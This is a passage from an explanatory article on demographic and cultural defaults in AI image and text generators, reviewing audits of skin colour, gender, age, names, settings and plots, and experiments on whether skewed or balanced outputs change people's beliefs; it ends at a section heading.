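# Cultural and demographic defaults in AI-generated text and images, and whether neutralising them is bias

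## What a default is and how a model comes to have one

A generative AI model produces text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts are underspecified, meaning that they leave open some attribute the output must show. A model's default for an attribute is what it tends to produce when the prompt leaves that attribute open. For example, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two commercial image generators the prompt "a person, photorealistic". A realistic picture of a person needs a face, so the image will show an apparent gender, an age, a skin colour, a build and a hairstyle. It will usually also show clothes and a background, which suggest a country, an income and a decade. Similarly, the prompt "write a story" leaves open the characters' names, the place and how people there earn a living.

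A default is a tendency rather than a fixed rule. For each prompt, a model has a learned probability distribution over possible outputs, and each run draws one sample from it. A single picture is weak evidence about that distribution, so Balestri ran each prompt 400 times per model. If nine in ten images for "a person" show someone under forty, youth is the default, even though no line of code specifies it and the tenth image may show a pensioner.

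No rule produces a model's default, so the default cannot be removed by deleting one. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, gave story-writing models lists of forbidden names, including common choices such as Elara and Elias. The stories then clustered on other names, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half.

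### From training data to output

The distribution comes first from the pictures and texts developers train the model on. For images, the best-studied case is LAION, a family of open datasets that pair pictures from the web with their captions. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the largest of these datasets and ran two automatic classifiers on the 79,902 usable faces they recovered. Both classifiers labelled 50 to 60 per cent of the faces as White and most as between 20 and 39 years old. One labelled 57 to 61 per cent as male, the other more than 70 per cent. These shares are rough, because such classifiers rely on appearance and often get race wrong, but both sets of results lean in the same direction. The multilingual half of the dataset was similar to the English half, though slightly more varied in race and even more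 male, so adding languages had done little to change who appears.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a model's behaviour follows from such counts. The study labelled nearly 200 million people in a smaller LAION dataset, then took a long list of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, it compared the share of women in the pictures captioned with it to the share in pictures that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, made from it. In a linear fit, the first share accounted for a little over 60 per cent of the variation in the second. The rest may come from indirect associations in the data or from the training process. The same comparison for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white.

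The captions in a model's training data shape its defaults, as do the faces in the images. In everyday English, people say "a nurse" and "a male nurse", but seldom "a female nurse". They treat the female nurse as normal and leave her gender unmentioned, which makes her the unmarked case, while the male nurse is the marked case, which they name and elaborate on. *Marked Personas* (2023) traces this idea from grammar, where English marks plurals with -s and leaves singulars unmarked, to social categories such as gender and race.

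van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found the pattern in the sentences that paid workers write to describe photographs. Over 1,014 images, Dutch and German describers called someone white only to set that person apart from someone of another ethnicity in the same picture, and English describers broke this habit five times. People who were not white often got an adjective such as "black" or "Asian" with no such contrast.

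What goes unmarked in a description depends on who writes it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a photograph of a woman whom English-speaking workers described as Asian and Chinese workers described as middle-aged. They also cite Japanese workers who repeatedly used "foreign" and "overseas" to describe pictures taken mostly in Europe and the United States.

In captions from Western countries, the plain words "man" and "person" accompany pictures of white people more often than pictures of anyone else, and a model trained on those captions learns from that pattern. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, shows the effect. According to *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), "a photo of a person" outscored "a photo of a white person" for about half the white faces in two collections and a third of those in another. For Black and Asian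 faces, the caption that named the race tended to score higher.

After this first stage, developers adjust a model using example answers and human ratings. In the usual method, people compare two outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the generator towards outputs with high predicted scores. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows the range of outputs because people like what is familiar. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that the answer that was more probable under an unadjusted language model tended to get the higher overall rating.

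*Verbalized Sampling* also derives the effect of the raters' liking for typical text. Among answers of equal merit, training raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to one, where α is the strength of that liking and β is the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Suppose a story about a surgeon could equally well use "he" or "she", and the original model writes "he" 60 times in 100. With a power of 3, the trained model writes "he" about 77 times in 100, even if the raters have no opinion about surgeons.

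One well-traced default does not fit neatly with that account, which predicts that training will exaggerate whatever was already likely. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for stories and kept getting the same few elements, including a lighthouse and a man called Elias. The name occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in contemporary novels. They could search for the source in one of the models, OLMo 3, because its training data is public. The name was about as rare in the data's web fiction as in novels. In the stories used for later adjustment, it occurred 52.7 times per million words, still far less often than in the output. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words most typical of the generated ones, though the share rose from 3 per cent in the example answers to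 11 per cent in the last stage of training. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which fill much of the remaining material, but they did not test this. A default can evidently come from a small, unrepresentative part of the data.

Some kinds of adjustment narrow the output more than others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the same OLMo model and measured how much sixteen answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

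| Version of the model | Change after example answers | Change after preference training | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version, with examples from two other models | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| General version, with examples from more sources | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | one stage only | 93% |

The losses are shares of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. In creative writing, however, an AI judge preferred the two narrowed versions' stories to the original model's more than 97 per cent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can also leave a model more varied than the human writing it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

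Image generators have reward models too, and their scores depend on who is in the picture. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) finds preferences about gender and ethnicity in the human ratings themselves. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took pictures of people from various groups, paired them with prompts that named no group, and altered the underlying noise to raise the score. Under two common reward models, more than 80 per cent of the pictures of Black people turned into pictures that a classifier labelled White. The ratings probably don't explain all of this, since optimising for CLIP, which learned from captions, turned about a quarter of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

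The settings used when the model runs also affect its defaults. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step the model estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the software amplifies the difference by a factor called the guidance scale. A higher scale gives sharper pictures that follow the prompt more closely, but *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) notes that it also suppresses rarer kinds of picture.

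In idealised form, guidance makes a model draw an image x for a prompt c with probability proportional to p(x) × p(c|x)^w, where p(x) is the probability of the image with no prompt, p(c|x) is how well the prompt fits it, and w is the guidance scale. If the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and pictures of men fit "surgeon" one and a half times as well as pictures of women, then 60 in 100 of the surgeons it draws are men at a scale of 1, and 77 in 100 at a scale of 3. Ratings can sharpen defaults in text in the same way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* that, in this idealised case, each group's share doesn't change with the scale if the fit has the same distribution in every group. In the ordinary models they tested, stronger guidance moved the output towards the majority group.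 Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat the scale as something an auditor has to vary. If unmarked captions make white faces a better fit for "a person", guidance should magnify that as well.

Language models have a comparable setting, the temperature, which makes unlikely words more or less frequent. Raising it is a poor way to broaden a narrow default, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that it adds more incoherence than novelty. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change at generation time alone can restore the lost variety. That seems too strong, because Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the original model's variety in creative writing by asking models for several answers with a probability attached to each. Much of the variety that training removed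 from the usual answers is therefore still in the model.

Two further steps change the text a model receives. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that accompanies every request. One line asking for varied people or British spelling shifts the outputs for all users without retraining. In prompt revision, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before an image model receives it, and may add an ethnicity or a style of furniture that the user never mentioned. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, note that users typically cannot switch this step off. Programmers can read the revised prompt through the developer's interface, but people using the ordinary website cannot. The picture alone does not show whether a default came from the image model or from the rewriting.

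### Defaults, stereotypes and lack of ability

A default is what a model fills in when the prompt leaves a detail unspecified, while a stereotype is what it associates with a group that has been named. Both can have the same source. Girrbach and colleagues found that the topics most typical of white women in LAION-400M included pregnancy and flowers, while those most typical of South Asian women included Bollywood and Indian religions. People from the default group appear in everyday contexts, and others appear in connection with their culture. Captions with crime words also accompanied people of Middle Eastern appearance about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. A model could learn from this data to leave Middle Eastern people out when asked for "a person" and to include them when asked for "a criminal", and correcting one of these tendencies would not correct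 the other.

Stereotypes become relevant mainly when there is user-specified context, meaning the user has said or clearly implied who, where or when is meant. Urman and colleagues compare the prompt "a living room" with the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Adapting an output to a particular country, language or culture is localisation, and a system that does it well should return a different room for the second prompt. One way to localise badly is flattening, which means reducing a culture to a few recurring words or images whatever the subject. If a living room, a bus stop and a police station in Italy all include terracotta and olive trees, the system has flattened Italy. Urman and colleagues regard flattening as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping, since a narrow vocabulary isn't always stereotyped.

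A model that cannot draw or write something even when the user asks for it outright lacks an ability, which is a separate fault from having a default. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers. The image generator Midjourney may respond to the word with a painting of a woman whose face is behind a cloud. They call such stock pictures "default images", but these are not defaults in the sense used here, because the user specified the subject and the model failed to recognise it. More varied defaults would not help this user, who needs a model that can draw the dish.

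### Neutralising a default

Neutralising is any deliberate step by a developer that moves the outputs for underspecified prompts away from the learned default. It takes two forms. Balancing varies an attribute across outputs, so that a request for a hundred doctors yields, say, fifty women and fifty men. Removing markers leaves the attribute out, as in a story whose narrator has no stated gender. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) cites an early example of removing markers, Google's 2020 decision to stop its image-labelling service from tagging people as "man" or "woman". This approach suits text and labels better than pictures, because a writer can leave a character's skin colour unsaid but a photorealistic portrait has to show one. Balancing pictures also has a limit, because a user who asks for only one still gets one particular person.

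Supporters of neutralising argue that a default that keeps leaving out the same people does representational harm, which comes from how a group is shown or left out rather than from the denial of a job, loan or service. Opponents argue that the developer is replacing a picture drawn from what people have written and photographed with one the developer chose, and that the user asked for neither.

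## What models produce when the prompt leaves people and places open

Whether developers should neutralise defaults depends partly on what the defaults are. To identify them, researchers run audits in which they send a model the same open prompt many times and count what it produces. In the audits of 2025 and 2026, the outputs consistently clustered around a few kinds of people, names and places. Which kinds depended on the model and on the prompt's wording and language.

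### Who appears in pictures of "a person"

Balestri tested two widely used image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each model received four prompts, 400 times each: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all followed by the word "photorealistic". An automatic classifier labelled 96.4 per cent of the 3,200 faces as white, with almost no difference between the models. It labelled 38 of OpenAI's 1,600 faces as Black and none of Google's. Nearly everyone looked like a young adult, with an average estimated age of 26.5 in Google's images and 31.7 in OpenAI's.

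The models had opposite defaults for gender. The classifier labelled 93.7 per cent of Google's faces as women and 70.6 per cent of OpenAI's as men. OpenAI's share of men varied widely between prompts that most English speakers would treat as interchangeable.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
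| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's model drew three women in 400 attempts at "a human being", but it drew a woman nearly three times in four when the prompt was "someone". An auditor using only one of these prompts could have reported a male or a female default, depending on which they chose. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected an older skew towards men. The audit could not test this because it covered only the models' outputs.

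Balestri classified the faces with DeepFace, a free software library that estimates gender, race and age. This is a weak point because DeepFace assigns every face to one of two genders and one of a few races, and an invented person has no actual race to check the answer against. Balestri also measured skin colour directly, after correcting for lighting, and graded it on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest).

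The two measurements are inconsistent. DeepFace labelled 38 of OpenAI's faces as Black, but only about four of that model's images had skin of type IV or darker. About 33 of Google's images had skin of type V or VI, and DeepFace labelled none of them as Black. When the prompt was "a person", 53.5 per cent of Google's faces were type III and 17.5 per cent type IV, a range that includes many people who would not call themselves white. Make-up may explain some of the mismatch, since Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, which makes skin measure darker. The 96 per cent figure is therefore much less exact than it looks. A safer conclusion, which both measurements support, is that both models rarely drew very dark skin.

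The pattern is similar when people do the labelling. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, took 25 prompts from university course materials and ran each ten times on OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Two annotators agreed on labels for all 500 images. Pictures of one person mostly showed men with light skin, while pictures of groups were usually mixed. The software engineering subject matter probably explains some of the male skew, but it cannot explain why pictures of groups differ from pictures of one person. Evidently a model can vary the people within a picture and still show similar people across separate pictures.

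A hint in the prompt does not always shift the default. According to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), Imagen 4 Fast generated far more white people than the other models tested, and too few Black people even for "a person from Baltimore", where most residents are Black.

Newer versions of a model don't necessarily produce more varied output. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared pictures of people in various jobs from four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of white faces rose slightly, from 56.7 per cent in the oldest version to 62.0 per cent in the newest. These shares are far below Balestri's, but the two audits used different prompts and models, so they don't contradict each other.

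Image models have defaults for everyday scenes too. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four drew a white couple. Each of the study's 1,831 scenes leaves open an attribute that has a known stereotype. Qwen-Image, a Chinese model, drew the stereotype in 52 per cent of its pictures and the opposite in 5 per cent. These rates do not apply to prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept those where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. About a third of the original scenes did.

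Image generators also tend to produce attractive faces when the prompt doesn't mention looks. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators prompts that mostly named a race or nationality, a sex and a job, but never mentioned attractiveness. They asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of a sample of the generated faces alongside photographs of real people. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the generated faces scored higher than the photographs, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. The generators tested included GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8.

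### Names, places and plots in stories

Defaults in stories are easier to measure, because software can count names and places without judging anyone's appearance. Hamilton and Mimno sent five versions of the request "write a story" to four models, 1,000 times each. The models were OLMo, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of just eleven words:

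- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
- the place "lighthouse"
- the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor

A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5 per cent. Claude titled 56 per cent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Hamilton and Mimno describe the typical setting as idyllic and pre-modern, so the default covers how people live as well as their names. The researchers chose small models to save money, but observed that larger models from the same families write similar stories. All the prompts were in English.

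The most common names vary by model and language. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected stories from 20 models in four languages and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from the same set of stories share a name. With ordinary prompting, this chance averaged 7.3 per cent, about the same as if each set used only fourteen equally common names. Having models reason before writing made no difference. Giving them a picture to write about reduced the repetition in four of the five model families that accept images.

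Plots repeat as well. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and its equivalents. The prompts named a nationality and mainly left the plot open. In most of the 11,800 stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and brings the community together, often by organising a festival.

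The details around this plot vary by country. In the Norwegian stories, girls wander into forests and meet spirits who warn that people and nature are out of balance. In one Ghanaian story, the young are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist teaches everyone traditional dances. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village for an education, but many come back. Olive trees appear in both the Israeli and the Palestinian stories. Romance is almost absent, and real conflicts appear only in softened form.

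Rettberg and Wigers tested whether the model would apply American story structures to every country. They found that the stories are alike, but did not clearly show that the shared plot is American. The best evidence for an American origin is the plot's resemblance to Hallmark films, American television films that were formulaic long before AI. The study also covers only one small model from 2024. The newer models that Hamilton and Mimno tested did not reproduce this plot exactly, but their stories also favour villages, old crafts and people who look after things from the past.

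### Whether the default culture is American

Researchers often describe the default culture of language models as Western or American. One way to test this is to compare what a model writes when the prompt names no culture with what it writes when the prompt names a particular country. Chang, Qu and Li (2026) did this with metaphors in *Metaphors We Compute By*. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts. The prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no culture, and the model answered each version 20 times, producing 600 metaphors.

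A second model converted each metaphor into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. For each concept, Chang and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each country and identified which average was closest to the average for metaphors with no named culture.

| Concept | Default significantly closer to the US than to | Default significantly closer than to the US to |
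|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | none |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | none |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | none | Japan |
| Family | none | none |

The default was closer to the American metaphors in six of the 20 comparisons, further from them in two, and not measurably different in 12. The results for time and death are fairly strong, but those for freedom and success pass only the loosest threshold for significance, which one or two of 20 comparisons would be expected to pass by chance. All the metaphors were in English, which may have pulled the default towards the United States.

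When the question is about culture itself, models often pick Japan. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions on subjects from food to politics, translated them into 24 languages and put them to eight models. They left the place open in each question, for example by asking what values shape family life in some region, and told the model to choose one. Another model then listed the countries each answer mentioned.

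The models most often mentioned countries where the language of the question is an official language. These countries made up 43 to 78 per cent of references, depending on the model. Among the remaining countries, Japan had the most mentions (about 13,300), followed by the United States (about 9,500). Japan led in five models, tied with the United States in one and came second in the other two.

The preference for Japan was particularly strong in English. Across the eight models, 10,560 answers to English questions contained 2,893 mentions of Japan. The countries where the study counts English as an official language, including the United States and India, were mentioned only about 3,300 times combined.

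Japan's lead depended on the topic. The United States came first in geography and economics, and Japan fell to third or fourth place in politics and history. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a question about customs leads the model to name a culture that English-language texts treat as distinctive. If so, the white default for "a person" and the Japanese default for "a culture" would both reflect which groups those texts treat as the norm and which they treat as distinctive.

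Fernandez de Landa and colleagues investigated when in training the preference appears. Using only English questions, they compared open models before and after developers adjusted them. The original models spread their answers more evenly across the countries they mentioned, while the adjusted ones concentrated on the United States and Japan. In the OLMo models, most of this change came when developers trained the models on example answers. The comparison is imperfect because the original models can only continue a text, so they needed differently worded prompts.

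### American and Chinese models

If a model's defaults reflect its developer's country, Chinese image generators should draw mostly Chinese people. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) compared four Western and four Chinese models in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. They collected 1,000 faces from each model using the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and labelled them with the FairFace classifier.

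| Model | Developed in | Women | Black | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | West | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% |
| Proteus | West | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | West | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| SANA | West | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Hunyuan | China | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-Image | China | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Kolors | China | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% |
| Wan2.1 | China | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% |

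Hunyuan was the only model with a clear East Asian default, and about 90 per cent of its faces were Asian. More than 80 per cent of the faces from Kolors, another Chinese model, were white. The only default that all eight models shared was to produce young faces.

The table also shows why checking one attribute at a time is not enough. If age, gender and race varied independently in Stable Diffusion 3.5, about 2.3 per cent of its faces would be young Black women, but the actual share was 0.6 per cent.

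Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's region of origin matters much less than the individual model. They averaged the results of the four Western models and of the four Chinese models, then measured the distance between the two averages on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For race, the distance was 0.02, while pairs of Western models differed by 0.31 on average and pairs of Chinese models by 0.46. This comparison exaggerates the similarity between the two groups because averaging cancels out opposite skews within a group, such as those of Hunyuan and Kolors, while the figures for pairs keep them. Individual models clearly differ a great deal, but four from each region are too few to rule out a regional effect.

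In text, several comparisons find differences between American and Chinese models. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, gave psychological questionnaires to versions 3.5 and 4 of both ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Each system's answers largely matched the values of the country its training data came from. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models favour autonomy and Chinese models favour harmony, though this is a four-page workshop paper. Multiple-choice answers about values are also only indirect evidence of what a model will put in a story.

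A model's answers can also depend on the language of the prompt. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes a study in which Lu, Song and Zhang asked ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in English and in Chinese, 100 times in each language. Both models gave more weight to relationships and to the context of an event when answering in Chinese. When asked in Chinese to recommend an insurance slogan, the AI was more likely than in English to choose one about "your family's future" over one about "your future". A difference between an American and a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence about their developers unless both models answered in the same language.

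### The language of the prompt

Earlier GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture even when the question was in another language. Wang, Jiao and colleagues found this in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* when they asked about things like holidays and songs. In 2026, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found instead that most answers named a country where people speak the language of the question. Newer models may have changed, but the tasks also differed, since the 2026 questions explicitly told the model to choose a place.

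The language of a question can affect which culture the answer reflects, even when the question has nothing to do with culture. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, and put them to five open models in six languages. They translated the answers into English and asked another model which culture each one reflected. In most cases it picked the culture associated with the original language. But it had to choose one of six cultures, so even an answer with very little cultural content received a label. The models tested were also small or medium-sized.

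The language a model reasons in may affect its answer more than the language of the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models were more reluctant to recommend a nuclear attack in Japanese than in English. When the researchers had a model read the question in one language and reason in another, the effect depended on the language of the reasoning. One version of Gemini did not show the effect.

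The effects of language are less predictable in image generators. When Wei and colleagues translated their prompt into Chinese for the four Chinese models, the share of white faces rose in three of them. The share of women in Kolors's images fell from 46.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, although the Chinese prompt was as gender-neutral as the English one. *BAFIS* (2026) found that pictures of people at work showed less gender skew with German prompts than with English ones, but more ethnic skew.

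Korean prompts also produced more biased photo-style pictures than English ones, according to *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026). The biased share was 18 per cent in English and 28 per cent in Korean for GPT Image 2, and 17 and 35 per cent for Nano Banana 2, though the fractions suggest only 60 or 70 pictures per language. Prompting in another language therefore often makes a text reflect its speakers' culture, but the people in pictures don't reliably look like those speakers.

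### How reliable the measurements are

The most reliable results come from counting words. Anyone can search a set of stories for "Elias", and two teams studying different sets of models have found heavy repetition of names. Identifying the country an answer refers to is almost as simple. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues checked 264 of their automatic labels and found that 98 per cent were correct. The preference for Japan therefore holds across eight models, though the evidence comes from one team, one form of question and models that are no longer current.

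Counts of faces are only as accurate as the classifier used. Wei and colleagues tested the FairFace classifier on real photographs, where it identified gender correctly 97 per cent of the time, race 90 per cent and age group 73 per cent. They also asked the image generators for people of a stated gender, race and age, and FairFace's labels usually matched the request. This check may overstate FairFace's accuracy, since a model asked for "a young Asian female" may draw an unusually typical face. In a small test of human judges, 19 people recognised white, Black and Asian faces at least 89 per cent of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Any audit's separate figures for those three groups are therefore very unreliable.

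Automatic scores can even get the direction of a trend wrong. Software scored Midjourney's faces as closer to ordinary looks in version 8 than in version 6, but in human ratings collected by Alvero and colleagues, the gap between generated faces and photographs grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points.

The default to young adults is well established, because it appears in models from both Western and Chinese companies and under different classifiers. Most image generators default to light skin, including those whose images Entezami and colleagues labelled by hand, though Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 are partial exceptions. There is no common default for gender. Several findings still rest on a single study of one or two models: the reversal caused by the word "someone", the plot shared by 236 countries, and the American slant of metaphors about time and death.

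## The case for correcting skewed defaults

Supporters of correction argue that people learn from skewed defaults who counts as a normal person, doctor or family. They also say these defaults leave out some users, who then have to do extra work every time they want a picture or story about someone like themselves.

The complaint about teaching rests partly on scale. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) cites an estimate that Stable Diffusion alone has 10 million users, who generate millions of images a day. Many other people see those images in advertisements, presentations and social media. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues warn of "the mass dissemination of stereotypes", which they think can lead to hostility, discrimination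 and violence. One user interviewed for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) feared that image generators would perpetuate "the idea that a non-Hispanic white man is the ideal".

The argument has four steps:

1. When a prompt leaves people and places open, a model mostly produces the same few kinds.
2. Seeing or using these outputs changes what people believe or do, for the worse.
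3. The developer can prevent this at low cost.
4. The developer should therefore prevent it.

Audits support the claim that outputs are skewed, although image generators differ in which gender they favour. Counting men and women in images of "a person" can also miss the stereotypes about particular traits that worry supporters of correction. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) analysed 1,344 images from three generators. Women outnumbered men for "person" and "warm person", but men outnumbered women for "competent person".

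### Whether pictures change beliefs

The best-known experiment on exposure used ordinary search results. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had three groups, totalling 423 American adults, search Google for images of 22 occupations, news text about those occupations, or, as a control, unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

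Ignoring direction, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after looking at images.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which uses how quickly people sort words to estimate their automatic associations. The image group linked men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did, and still did so three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because implicit scores varied more between their studies than explicit ratings did.

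This experiment compared images with text, not skewed images with balanced ones. It is good evidence that pictures strengthen gender associations, but it does not show how much a more varied set of pictures would help.

Glickman and Sharot tested the effect of AI-generated pictures in an experiment with 100 people. Participants repeatedly chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six people: a man and a woman from each of three groups, white, Asian and Black. Some participants then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, while others saw abstract patterns. White men made up 85 per cent of the Stable Diffusion pictures. When participants repeated the task, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent among those who had seen the pictures. Among those who had seen the patterns, it went from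 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

The most direct test of correction comes from AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They showed Americans six AI-generated pictures, then asked them to estimate how common a trait is in the group pictured. For example, some participants saw six white journalists and others saw six journalists of different races, and both groups estimated what percentage of American journalists are white. Other questions covered how many people in jobs such as accounting are men, how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads.

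Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw varied pictures gave lower estimates on all four questions. Those who saw uniform pictures gave higher estimates on every question except the share of white workers. It made no difference whether the researchers credited the pictures to AI or to an artist. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), a study of popular culture, reports survey experiments with results in the same direction.

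The study's design limits what can be concluded from it. Participants had to describe each person's appearance, including the attribute in question, just before giving their estimate, which drew attention to that attribute. A lower estimate may also be less accurate. If most people in a job are white, six varied pictures could move viewers' estimates further from the true share.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reported weaker results from a larger sample. In three studies, 1,881 Americans tried what they believed was a new image generator. Most saw four pictures for each of twelve occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and the researchers controlled how many of the four showed women. Participants then took an implicit association test, on which higher scores mean a stronger link between men and brilliance.

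| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 0.18 | not tested |
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| Three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the link. Pictures that reversed the stereotype, with only female physicists and male nurses, weakened it in Study 1. In Study 2 they produced a lower score than no pictures, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and in Study 3 they had no effect. Participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance did not measurably change. Showing equal numbers of women and men made no difference in either study that tried it, which is awkward for supporters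 because balancing often aims for an equal split.

The findings are compatible if a few pictures can easily change someone's guess about who does a job, but seldom change associations held since childhood. AI may have more influence when it comments directly on the person someone is judging. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to fit strangers' faces, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The researchers conclude that AI without safeguards will amplify existing gender bias, and that AI with safeguards can eliminate or even reverse it.

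Defaults can also spread through the pictures that users choose to keep. In five experiments with 2,994 American adults, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025, *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*) found that the more stereotyped pictures there were to choose from, the more likely people were to pick one. Awareness of the stereotypes could lead people to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless. A user can therefore notice a default, think it doesn't matter, and still pass it on to an audience.

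### Writing suggestions and Western styles

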